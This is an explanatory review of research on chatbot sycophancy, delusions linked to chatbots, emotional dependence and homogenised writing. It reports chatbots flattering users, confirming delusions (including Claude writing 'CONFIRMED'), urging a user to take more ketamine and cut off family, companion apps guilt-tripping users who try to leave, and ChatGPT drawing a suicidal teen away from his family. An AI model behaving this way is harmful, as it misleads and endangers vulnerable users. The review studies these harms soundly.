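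The test on the 2,000 posts can't fully separate flattery from poor judgement. The verdict went against the poster in every one, so a model that tossed a coin would have scored about as badly as these did. On ordinary requests for advice, the comparison leaves out replies that didn't clearly approve or disapprove, which left only 885 out of 3,027 for the typical model. Cheng and colleagues got the same pattern when they counted the other replies in different ways. The models are also old by now. According to their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues ran the tests between March and August 2025 on GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash and seven open models.

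They then ran three experiments on 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom the Reddit community had condemned, and read a reply that either supported or criticised that person. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight turns. Hidden instructions made the model treat the participant's conduct as either justified or unjustified.

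| Experiment | Participants | Change in feeling "in the right" | Change in willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, in a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply presented as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The changes are differences between participants who read flattering replies and those who read critical ones. Repairing the conflict meant apologising, doing something to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery. Flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may explain part of the difference.

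Participants preferred the flattering replies. In the live chats, they rated these about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model's competence 8% more and its integrity 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use the model again for similar questions. Many called the flattering replies "objective" or "fair", and in the experiment that varied the supposed author, the flattery most affected those who thought their adviser was objective. Participants trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

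The main weakness of the experiments is that they had no neutral condition. In the live chats, one version of GPT-4o was biased towards the user and the other against, and nobody knew who had really been at fault. Some of the people the first version supported may have deserved support. Part of the gap in the table must also be there because criticism made people less sure of themselves. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the missing baseline, and say that participants often took neutral replies as approval anyway. They also measured intentions straight after the conversation. One conversation probably won't end many friendships if those intentions fade as quickly as the effects of political persuasion do.

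### Politics and self-regard

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found a similar pattern with political opinions. In three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models, short conversations with a flattering chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. A chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. The flattering chatbot also made people more likely to consider themselves above average in traits such as intelligence and empathy.

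People consistently chose the flattering chatbot when they could. They considered it unbiased and thought the disagreeable one highly biased. A campaign's chatbot would struggle to hold people's attention, but a flattering one doesn't, because its users come back by choice and don't notice its bias.

Rathje and colleagues traced users' more extreme attitudes to the one-sided facts the chatbot supplied, and their enjoyment to its validation. For example, someone who believes that rent control always fails becomes more convinced because the chatbot gives her five more reasons, and enjoys the conversation because it calls her thoughtful. Since facts and validation are separate parts of a reply, a company could in principle keep the validation and make the facts more balanced. The study was still an unreviewed preprint when PsyPost covered it in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions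 that they are better than average*.

### How agreement adds up

One flattering reply can't do much to a belief, but the effect may build up when a person keeps returning to the same idea and treats each agreement as new evidence.

Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that he has made a great mathematical discovery, which is odds of 1 to 9. He assumes that his assistant agrees with 90% of good ideas and only 30% of bad ones. Each time it agrees, he should therefore triple the odds. After five agreements they are 243 to 9, or 27 to 1, and he is about 96% sure. But suppose the assistant really agrees with 80% of bad ideas. Each agreement should then multiply the odds by only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and five of them would bring him to about 17%. His arithmetic is correct in both cases. His mistake is about the assistant. (Even 17% is too generous if the five agreements come in one conversation,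 since the fifth will largely repeat the first.)

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a fuller version of this argument. Their simulated user reasons by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence. She is unsure which of two things is true, for example whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and begins at 50%. Each round has four steps:

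1. She states an opinion, choosing it at random in proportion to her current beliefs.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence.
3. It either reports one of them at random, or flatters her by making whichever claim best supports what she has just said, true or not. The probability of flattery is π.
4. She updates her belief and the next round begins.

Each piece of evidence changes the odds by a factor of only 1.5, but a trusting user who hears twelve more claims for the false view than for the true one will go from 50% to more than 99% confidence in the false view. Chandra and colleagues called this a catastrophic delusional spiral. They ran 10,000 conversations at each level of π and counted how many reached this point within 100 rounds.

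In this model, users almost never became certain of the falsehood when the chatbot didn't flatter them. This became significantly more common when the chatbot flattered in only one reply out of ten, and when it always flattered, half the users ended up certain of the falsehood. The other half ended up certain of the truth, for equally bad reasons. The chatbot supports whatever the user said last, so the drift comes from the feedback between them and not from any attempt to persuade. The catalogues described nothing like this, since their manipulators nearly always served somebody's goal.

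Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. First they stopped the chatbot from making false claims, so that it could flatter only by choosing which true facts to mention. Spirals became rarer but didn't disappear. Next they told the user exactly how the chatbot might flatter and let her infer from its replies how often it did. This helped a good deal. She could easily detect heavy flattery, and the remaining danger was greatest at moderate levels. A chatbot limited to true facts misled this informed user more often than one that invented things, probably because selective truth leaves fewer signs.

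"Even in ideal Bayesians" makes the result sound more surprising than it is, because the trusting user reasons ideally but is badly wrong about her source. Probability theory limits the informed user's risk. If she starts at 50% and has the right expectations about the chatbot, she will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over all the levels of flattery she considers possible. That small risk could still affect many people across a billion users, and real users do worse than perfect reasoners. Two men whose cases reached the newspapers came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but carried on anyway.

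The simulated user also talks to nobody else. A few conversations with a friend who laughed at the idea, instead of adjusting to her opinions, could stop the spiral. The model therefore fits isolated people best. It shows how a spiral could happen, but can't be used to estimate how often spirals occur.

### Delusions linked to chatbots

One of the two men was Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks, according to press reports collected by Chandra and colleagues, he believed he was trapped in a false universe. The chatbot advised him to take more ketamine and cut off his family, and he did both. The other man, Allan Brooks, became convinced he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. By late 2025 the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases of this kind, and press reports linked serious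 ones to at least 14 deaths and five wrongful-death lawsuits.

Newspapers often call this "AI psychosis", which isn't a recognised diagnosis. The label also suggests that AI is known to be the cause, but the reports mostly establish only that the chatbot use and the symptoms occurred together.

A clinician treating such a patient can read the chat logs to see whether the strange idea or the chatbot's support for it came first, and how the idea grew from day to day. Relatives can describe what the person was like before. If the belief weakens once the person stops using the chatbot, that also suggests the chatbot played a part. The clinician might reasonably conclude from this evidence that the chatbot made a delusion worse or shaped its content.

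It's much harder to say that the person would have stayed well without the chatbot. Someone on the edge of a psychotic episode may stop sleeping, withdraw from friends and spend whole nights typing, so heavy use could be an early symptom as well as a cause. Ketamine can also produce a sense of unreality, and Torres was already taking it when the chatbot encouraged him to take more. Delusions tend to feature the technology of their time, including radio and television in the past, so the presence of a chatbot in a delusion is weak evidence of what started it.

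Counting cases doesn't show whether chatbots cause additional psychosis either. Suppose that 20 in every 100,000 people develop a psychosis each year for reasons unrelated to AI. Among a billion users, that would be 200,000 people a year, many of whom would have been talking to a chatbot at the time. Three hundred documented cases could easily come from that group. They could also be a small fraction of a real increase, because most families never contact a journalist or a campaign group. To find out, researchers would have to compare rates of new illness among heavy users and similar people who don't use chatbots, preferably over several years.

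The evidence that flattery contributes to people losing their grip on reality is stronger than the evidence that it is the sole cause. The experiments show that flattery makes ordinary people more certain, and the simulations show how certainty can build up. People who are already losing their grip on reality are probably affected too.

### What Anthropic found in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) sampled 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week of December 2025, whereas press reports start with people who came to harm. The four researchers, two of them from Anthropic, used Claude to sort the conversations so that no one had to read them. They looked for three kinds of "disempowerment": people coming to believe false things, adopting value judgements that aren't their own, and acting against their own values.

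The researchers could seldom see what users did next, so they mainly rated the potential for harm. They rated the potential for false beliefs as severe when the assistant confirmed a delusion, such as a government plot against the user, or supplied invented information. This happened in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. The rate is for Claude, and the researchers expect it to differ for other assistants.

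Conversations distorted reality most often through flattering validation and rarely through outright invention. A rule that an assistant may state only true facts, one of the remedies in Chandra and colleagues' model, would therefore miss much of the problem. In the worst examples, users described being stalked by organised networks or having a divine mission, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED". Most users in this group sought validation and built on it, and the distortion usually grew as the conversation went on.

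Some conversations contained signs that harm had already occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of it. Most still held the belief. In another 0.018%, users had typically sent messages Claude had drafted, often to a partner or relative, and regretted it. One wrote "it wasn't me". About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the potential for moderate or severe harm, the highest share of any topic, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

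Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Ratings were also above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. This contrast is probably the clearest evidence that ratings can't be relied on to detect false beliefs. A user who has come to believe in a conspiracy theory is grateful for the help and, unlike one who regrets sending a text message, doesn't know that anything went wrong.

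This is observational work on single conversations, so it can show flattery and delusion growing together over fifty messages, but not whether the user had already held the belief for years. The classifiers also make mistakes, although more than 95% of their ratings came within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the potential for harm rose during 2025, most sharply around June. Sharma, McCain and colleagues don't know why. New models came out around then, but the people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

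### Can companies train it away?

A sceptic can fairly reply that flattery is a product fault like any other. Researchers can test for it, and companies can change the training. The scheming machine in the catalogues, by contrast, would hide its faults from the people testing it.

There is some evidence that sycophancy can be reduced. OpenAI removed the worst of its model's flattery within days. Sharma, Tong and colleagues got more truthful answers from Claude 2's preference model simply by having it score answers as though the user had explicitly asked for the truth. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) cites two other methods that reduce sycophancy, according to their papers' titles. One trains models on simple artificial examples, and the other penalises signs of sycophancy inside the model.

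The repairs are far from enough to solve the problem. Cheng and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, months before the update that OpenAI withdrew, and it still told people they were right when the Reddit community had condemned them. The April version was an extreme case, but ordinary versions also flattered users.

Anthropic's later training also had mixed results. Sharma, McCain and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and let one of Anthropic's preference models choose the best. Anthropic had trained that model to value honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. The answers it chose were hardly less disempowering than the average answer, though raw thumbs-up data would suggest a worse result. In October 2026, Yao and colleagues still found capitulation in every fully trained open model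 they tested. None of these studies repeats the same test on the same commercial assistant from year to year, so they can't show how much flattery has fallen since the update.

Sycophancy is also hard to measure. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found five definitions of sycophancy in the research and criticized all five for not checking what people perceive as flattery. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied three suspected types of sycophancy in 948 situations where a user puts pressure on the model. A program that read only the replies identified the type 57.8% of the time, but the three types were perfectly distinguishable inside the model. A company could therefore suppress one type and improve its test scores while leaving the other two unchanged.

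*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) suggests a simple check, which is to offer a chatbot two opposite hunches, such as that films are getting longer and that they are getting shorter, and see whether it encourages both. When Gemini 3 Pro was given the idea for that paper, the reply called it a "strong, timely, and high-impact research topic".

It's also unclear how much an assistant should agree with its users. Users are often right when they object, and an assistant that never gave way would be useless in a different way. The non-flattering GPT-4o in the live chats condemned everyone who talked to it, which nobody would want in a product.

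The commercial incentive may be the hardest part to change, because people prefer the flattering version and say they will return to it. Rathje and colleagues found that the validation people enjoyed was not what made them more extreme, and Cheng and colleagues found that a warm tone did not affect how people judged their own conduct. A company could therefore solve part of the problem by keeping the warmth and having the assistant mention the other person's side. But because people tend to hear a neutral reply as approval, the assistant would sometimes have to say outright that the user was wrong, and users rate such answers lower.

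## Do people become emotionally dependent on chatbots, and are they harmed?

Some people become emotionally dependent on chatbots, though probably only a small share of users. In experiments lasting about a month, people grew more attached to a friendly chatbot, but their mental health did not measurably improve or worsen. Chatbots can relieve loneliness for a day or a week, though regular use seems to replace some contact with other people. The worst harms on record are suicides, for which the evidence comes from individual cases.

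### How attachment forms

Barnes imagined a companion designed to win a person's affection. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) argues that emotional use more often starts with a practical task. For example, a woman asks ChatGPT to soften an email to a colleague, mentions how angry she is, and gets a sympathetic reply along with the draft. She wasn't looking for comfort, but the next time she is upset, she knows ChatGPT can offer it.

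People can message a chatbot at two in the morning and tell it something shameful without worrying that a friend will think less of them. Its sympathy often surprises them, so each good experience raises their expectations of the chatbot. Human support, which depends on whether a friend is awake and in the mood to listen, starts to look worse by comparison. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning earlier choices make the same choice more likely next time.

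A chatbot's design can strengthen a user's attachment to it. A chatbot with memory can ask how the user's job interview went, and a persona gives it a name, a sense of humour and perhaps an invented past. Companies that measure success by time spent and return visits also have a reason to make their chatbots agreeable.

Some companion apps put more direct pressure on their users. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reports interviews with people whose companions claimed to have needs. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure it of her love. When another user's parents objected to her going to a concert, her companion suggested they might not understand how much it meant to her. These interviews can't show how common such messages are.

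A widower who chats with a companion chatbot every evening is a regular user, and if he would be sad to lose it, he is also attached. He is dependent only if the chatbot also displaces other people and he can't cut back. He is harmed if his life is worse than it would have been without the chatbot, which is the hardest of these to establish. Someone can also be harmed without being dependent, for instance by one bad reply from a chatbot during a crisis.

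Young users make much the same distinction. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companions, one user describes using one almost daily while "giving up sleep, schoolwork, and contact with people".

### A month of daily conversation

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports one of the first large trials, run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In the trial, 981 people used ChatGPT daily for four weeks, producing more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each pairing a way of communicating (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a kind of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use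 of it.

The groups did not differ significantly on these outcomes, but the people who chose to use the chatbot most did consistently worse, whichever group they were in. That second result is only a correlation. The expressive voice was assigned at random, but participants decided how long to talk, and someone having a bad month might well talk for longer. Because everyone used a chatbot, the trial also can't show whether four weeks of chatting is better or worse than none.

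Shi and colleagues, who include two of the original researchers, report another outcome from the same trial. At the start and the end, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those assigned to personal conversations, the preference for a human fell by 10.3% and the preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those assigned to impersonal topics, neither preference changed much. Because the topics were assigned at random, the personal conversations probably caused the shift. This was a change in stated preference, though, and the trial didn't find that these participants saw other people less.

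Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, changed the chatbot's behaviour much more sharply. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its replies in a chosen direction. Adding the vector made Meta's Llama 3.1 joke, express emotion, claim life experience and show an interest in the relationship, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers set the vector's strength with a multiplier between −1 and +1, which let them test five versions like doses of a drug.

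The 2,028 participants, all British adults, talked to their version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also decided at random whether each person discussed emotional matters or politics, and whether the model could use the earlier conversations. The table compares people given a relationship-seeking version with people given a relationship-avoiding one.

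| Outcome | Difference, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling that the model understood them | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Seeing the model as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The warm models produced more attachment but were no more useful. They also didn't affect participants' emotional health (a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or their social health (a combined measure of loneliness and social connection). People felt slightly better straight after a conversation with a warm model, but this benefit shrank over the weeks.

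Participants rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Over the same period, they became sadder about conversations ending. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the distinction in addiction research between liking something and wanting it. They estimate that wanting grew while liking declined in 23% of participants, a pattern they consider a sign of dependency.

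About 25% of people who used the warm models were in this group, against 21% of those who used the cold models, a difference of one extra person for every 23 users. Most of the people in the 23% would apparently have been there even with a cold model, so the figure is not the share of people who became dependent. The rise in sadness also came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and some of it may have been ordinary regret that the study was ending. The increase from the warm models is still evidence of a real effect, and it was larger when the conversations were also emotional, at about one extra person in 11.

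Memory of earlier conversations had little effect on attachment, perhaps because the warm models seemed personal even without it. Attachment was strongest at a multiplier of +0.5 and weaker at the maximum, where the friendliness seems to have put people off. The typical model released in 2025 scored about +0.3 on the same scale, and scores were rising. Preference training may be partly responsible, because raters usually judge single conversations and people like warmth most at first.

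### Two weeks without AI

For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who spent at least 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. The researchers blocked more than thirty AI assistants in these people's browsers. Half of the participants, chosen at random, went without AI for 14 days and the others for one day.

The people who went without for two weeks became less lonely than the others by 0.10 standard deviations, a small effect that would move a person of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile. They also saw more people in person and felt better supported, but their mood and general wellbeing didn't improve. Two weeks after the trial ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

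Few of these people used ChatGPT mainly for company. About four in five had used AI for social purposes at some point, but productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of them, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. Some said that during the two weeks they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have put to an AI. Someone who asks a neighbour how to bleed a radiator may end up staying for coffee, and someone who asks ChatGPT misses that chance. People can lose this kind of contact without being emotionally dependent on a chatbot, so measures of attachment would miss the loss.

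The trial has limitations. Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness, and people who have given something up often expect to feel better. Only 442 participants answered the final survey. Zhao and colleagues also recruited only people who would accept $40 a week to stop using AI, so the trial probably missed the most dependent users, who would find it hardest to agree.

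### Do chatbots relieve loneliness?

The best-known evidence of a benefit comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), in which Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues report that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. Stanford Social Innovation Review quotes their conclusion that companions reduce "momentary feelings of loneliness" over a day and a week. Feeling heard seems to explain much of the effect, as Weizenbaum suspected when he watched people use ELIZA.

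Longer trials have been less encouraging. In one, 296 students in their first term at university spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI or writing one sentence a day in a journal. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that only those who texted a person became less lonely, and that the chatbot did no better than the journal. Studying new students favours human contact, since the stranger they text might become a friend.

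A 21-day trial summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) compared daily chats with an AI companion to daily word games. Among 183 participants, the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, which is evidence against the view that companions are inherently addictive.

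The largest experiment, from the economics network CESifo, suggests possible harm. It followed more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks and found that people could enjoy their conversations with a chatbot and still end up feeling lonelier (described in Osmonbekov, 2026, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*).

By contrast, PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* reports that very lonely Chinese students who used the companion app Replika were less lonely after one, three and five months. The study ran much longer than the others, but people who are unusually lonely at the start of a study often become less lonely anyway, as they make friends or a difficult period ends. The result therefore depends heavily on the comparison group.

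These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a conversation with a chatbot can make someone feel better that evening without giving them more friends a month later. Whether it benefits them also depends on what they would otherwise do. A student who could text a classmate seems to be better off doing that. A housebound man with nobody to call might otherwise spend the evening alone, so even an hour of relief is worth something to him. Most of these studies also tested ordinary chatbots or companions. Programs designed as therapy have done better in trials with young people, reducing distress by a small to moderate amount.

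### Lonely people choose chatbots

Surveys often find that people who use companion chatbots heavily are lonelier than people who don't. If lonely people were more likely to become heavy users, surveys would find this even if chatbots had no effect on loneliness.

Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, of whom 200 are lonely. Half of the lonely people use a companion chatbot, and so do a fifth of the others. That makes 260 users, of whom 100, or 38%, are lonely, while only 14% of the non-users are. If the chatbot then cures 20 of its users of loneliness, 31% of users are still lonely, more than double the share among non-users, so a survey could make a helpful product look harmful. Real users do differ in this way. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a sample of student Replika users in which 90% were lonely, far more than among comparable students.

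PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes a study that surveyed the same people every four months. Lonely people tended to use chatbots more later, and people who used chatbots more tended to be lonelier later, which suggests that each may lead to the other. But on a broader measure of social connection, the study found only the link from feeling less connected to later chatbot use, and the researchers urged caution.

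*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more involved with the chatbots in the first survey tended to be more involved in the second, and greater involvement in the second was associated with lower wellbeing. Time spent with other people in person seemed to account for most of that association.

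This is consistent with chatbots replacing human company, but the researchers measured later chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing in the same survey, so the order in which they changed is unclear. Someone might have become depressed first, then stopped seeing friends and turned to the app. The indirect effects were also very small, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. Of the 439 people, 108 had stopped using Character.AI, so for many users the habit wasn't permanent.

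Averages may also hide the people most at risk. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), wellbeing was lower among people with few social ties who used companions for emotional support. These people have the most to gain from a companion that works, but their low wellbeing is also the most likely to have other causes.

### How many people are affected?

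Emotional use of AI is common. Kirk and colleagues surveyed their British participants before their trial, and 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Only 4% did so daily, and most used general assistants such as ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 national survey in the United States in which about three-quarters of teenagers had tried an AI companion and more than half used one at least a few times a month. These figures measure use, and they don't distinguish a teenager who role-plays with a chatbot for fun from one who has stopped seeing friends.

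*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) found that a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the most emotional messages. The study used software to look for emotional cues in more than 3 million conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users.

OpenAI estimated the size of the problem in October 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the share of weekly users whose conversations showed each of three signs. Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) put the number of weekly users at more than 800 million, which gives these totals:

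| Sign in a given week | Share of users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

The rows can't be added together, because one person can show several signs. If the share in the first row had stayed the same as ChatGPT grew to 1.2 billion weekly users, it would come to 1.8 million people. That assumption is doubtful, because OpenAI has since changed its models.

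OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change such low percentages. Suppose that 0.10% of users are heavily attached, and that the software finds all of them but also wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the rest. It would report 0.15%, and a third of the people it flagged would be false alarms. It could also miss people, since someone who has dropped all their friends may never mention it to ChatGPT. A weekly figure also leaves out people who showed the signs only in other weeks, so the total over a year would be higher.

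The suicide figure does not show whether ChatGPT causes suicidal thoughts, since any group of 800 million people includes many who have them. Some of these people may have found help through ChatGPT. The figure indicates how often an assistant faces a conversation in which a bad reply could be very dangerous.

### Deaths and lawsuits

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who died by suicide after becoming deeply attached to a chatbot on the Character.AI app. A federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to go ahead in May 2025. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle it and other families' lawsuits, so no jury will decide what part the chatbot played in his death.

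Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in California in August 2025. Shi and colleagues quote the family's testimony to the US Senate, which says ChatGPT told Adam that his brother knew only the side of him he chose to show, while ChatGPT had "seen it all". OpenAI denied responsibility in its reply to the court that November, and several more families and users sued the company the same month.

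As with the reported delusions, nobody can know what would have happened in these cases without the chatbot. But fault doesn't depend entirely on that. A chat log can show that a product encouraged a suicidal teenager to confide in it instead of his family, and that is a serious failure whether or not he would have lived without it.

OpenAI admitted to failures of this general kind in *Helping people when they need it most*, which says that its systems had not always behaved as intended in sensitive situations. It lists long conversations as a weak point, and these are the kind an attached user is most likely to have. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI planned to strengthen protections for teenagers, let users name trusted contacts and send some distressing conversations to models that reason for longer before answering.

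In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that replies to emotionally reliant users broke its guidelines about 80% less often than in August. Clinicians who compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o on difficult conversations of this kind found 42% fewer undesirable replies. OpenAI wrote the guidelines, chose the conversations and recruited the clinicians, who agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The improvement is believable, but its size is hard to judge from outside.

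### Losing a companion, or trying to leave one

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and users protested again.

The protests show that some people were strongly attached to a particular model, and that such attachment can make it harder for a company to switch a system off. They don't show how many protesters were dependent, because people also complain when a company withdraws a tool they like for writing or work.

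*Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion chatbot over more than a year, during a lonely and stressful period. An update then made the chatbot colder and more distant. The user knew it wasn't human, but still felt rejected, grieved for it, and gave it up completely.

Leaving by choice can be difficult too. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,200 real goodbyes on six popular companion apps. In more than a third of them, the app replied with a tactic to delay the user, such as making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, the same tactics made people stay and send more messages, mostly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made people more likely to say they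 would stop using the app, so a company that uses them may eventually lose customers.

### Laws on companion chatbots

California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and to have a procedure for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Families can sue over violations.

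China's rules on human-like interaction services took effect in July 2026. The draft its internet regulator published in December 2025 dealt with dependence more directly than California's law does. It prohibited companies from designing products to replace social contact or make users dependent, and it required a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use.

Shi and colleagues think that laws like California's target the wrong products and timescale. They want the law to clearly cover general assistants, since most people who seek comfort from AI use those. They also want companies to tell users when a conversation shifts from a task to emotional support, to limit how much a chatbot remembers from such conversations, and to pay for independent audits of whether heavy users have less human contact.

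The evidence for these proposals is uneven. The deactivation trial supports including general assistants, because its participants became less lonely even though most had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. The case for limiting memory is weaker, since memory made little difference to attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial. Nobody seems to have tested the notices on people who are already attached. A notice in the middle of a confession might have felt like another rejection to the user who grieved when their companion became colder.

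## Are chat assistants making opinions more alike?

Chat assistants make people's writing more alike, and they seem to make people's ideas somewhat more alike too. There is less evidence that they do the same to opinions. In experiments, an assistant with a built-in slant shifts its users' opinions towards it, but no published field study seems to have shown that opinions have become more alike across a whole population. A flattering assistant might even drive opinions apart, because it repeats each user's views back to them in a stronger form.

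Wording, ideas and beliefs can each converge without the others. Suppose three hundred residents use the same assistant to help them write to their council about a planned bypass. The letters may share phrases such as "a balanced approach", even though half support the road and half oppose it. They may share ideas, so that everyone discusses noise and house prices and nobody mentions the flood plain. Or the residents may come to share a belief, and all oppose the road. The council can ignore the shared phrases, but it would miss useful information if nobody thought of the flood plain.

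### Wording

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, hired 38 writers to write 300 short essays on ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with suggestions from GPT-3, and one with suggestions from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had adjusted with human feedback. The writers accepted about 70% of the suggestions they asked for, and the models supplied roughly a third of the text.

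Repeats made up 2.3% of the five-word sequences in the essays people wrote with InstructGPT, compared with 0.9% in those they wrote alone. Plain GPT-3 made no significant difference, although people used it just as much. This suggests that training on human feedback, which also encourages flattery, made InstructGPT's text less varied. The words people typed themselves were as varied as in the essays written alone, so the similarity came from the suggestions they accepted.

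*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews studies outside the laboratory which found that writing style had become less varied on Reddit and in scientific papers. College application essays written by language models also vary less than human-written ones, and sound more like those of affluent applicants. Trends on a website can have other causes, such as a change in who posts there, but these trends are consistent with the experiments. The evidence for convergence is strongest for wording.

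### Ideas

Padmakumar and He also had a language model reduce each essay to its key points, about seven per essay, and counted how many were distinct. At one setting of their measure, 94% were distinct when people wrote alone and 88% when they wrote with InstructGPT. The overlap between the key points of essays on the same topic rose by about 8%, from 0.154 to 0.166 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Stories show a similar effect. In Doshi and Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024), 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story for young readers. Some had no help, some could ask GPT-4 for one opening idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Writers who could ask for up to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty than those without AI, and the least inventive writers gained the most.

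But the stories written with AI help were also more alike. Among stories written without help, similarity scores spanned about 8 points out of 100. Access to one AI idea raised similarity by 10.7% of that span, and access to five raised it by 8.9%. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by taking the idea but the collection becomes less varied. Readers who saw only one story each would notice that it was better but couldn't tell that the stories had become more alike.

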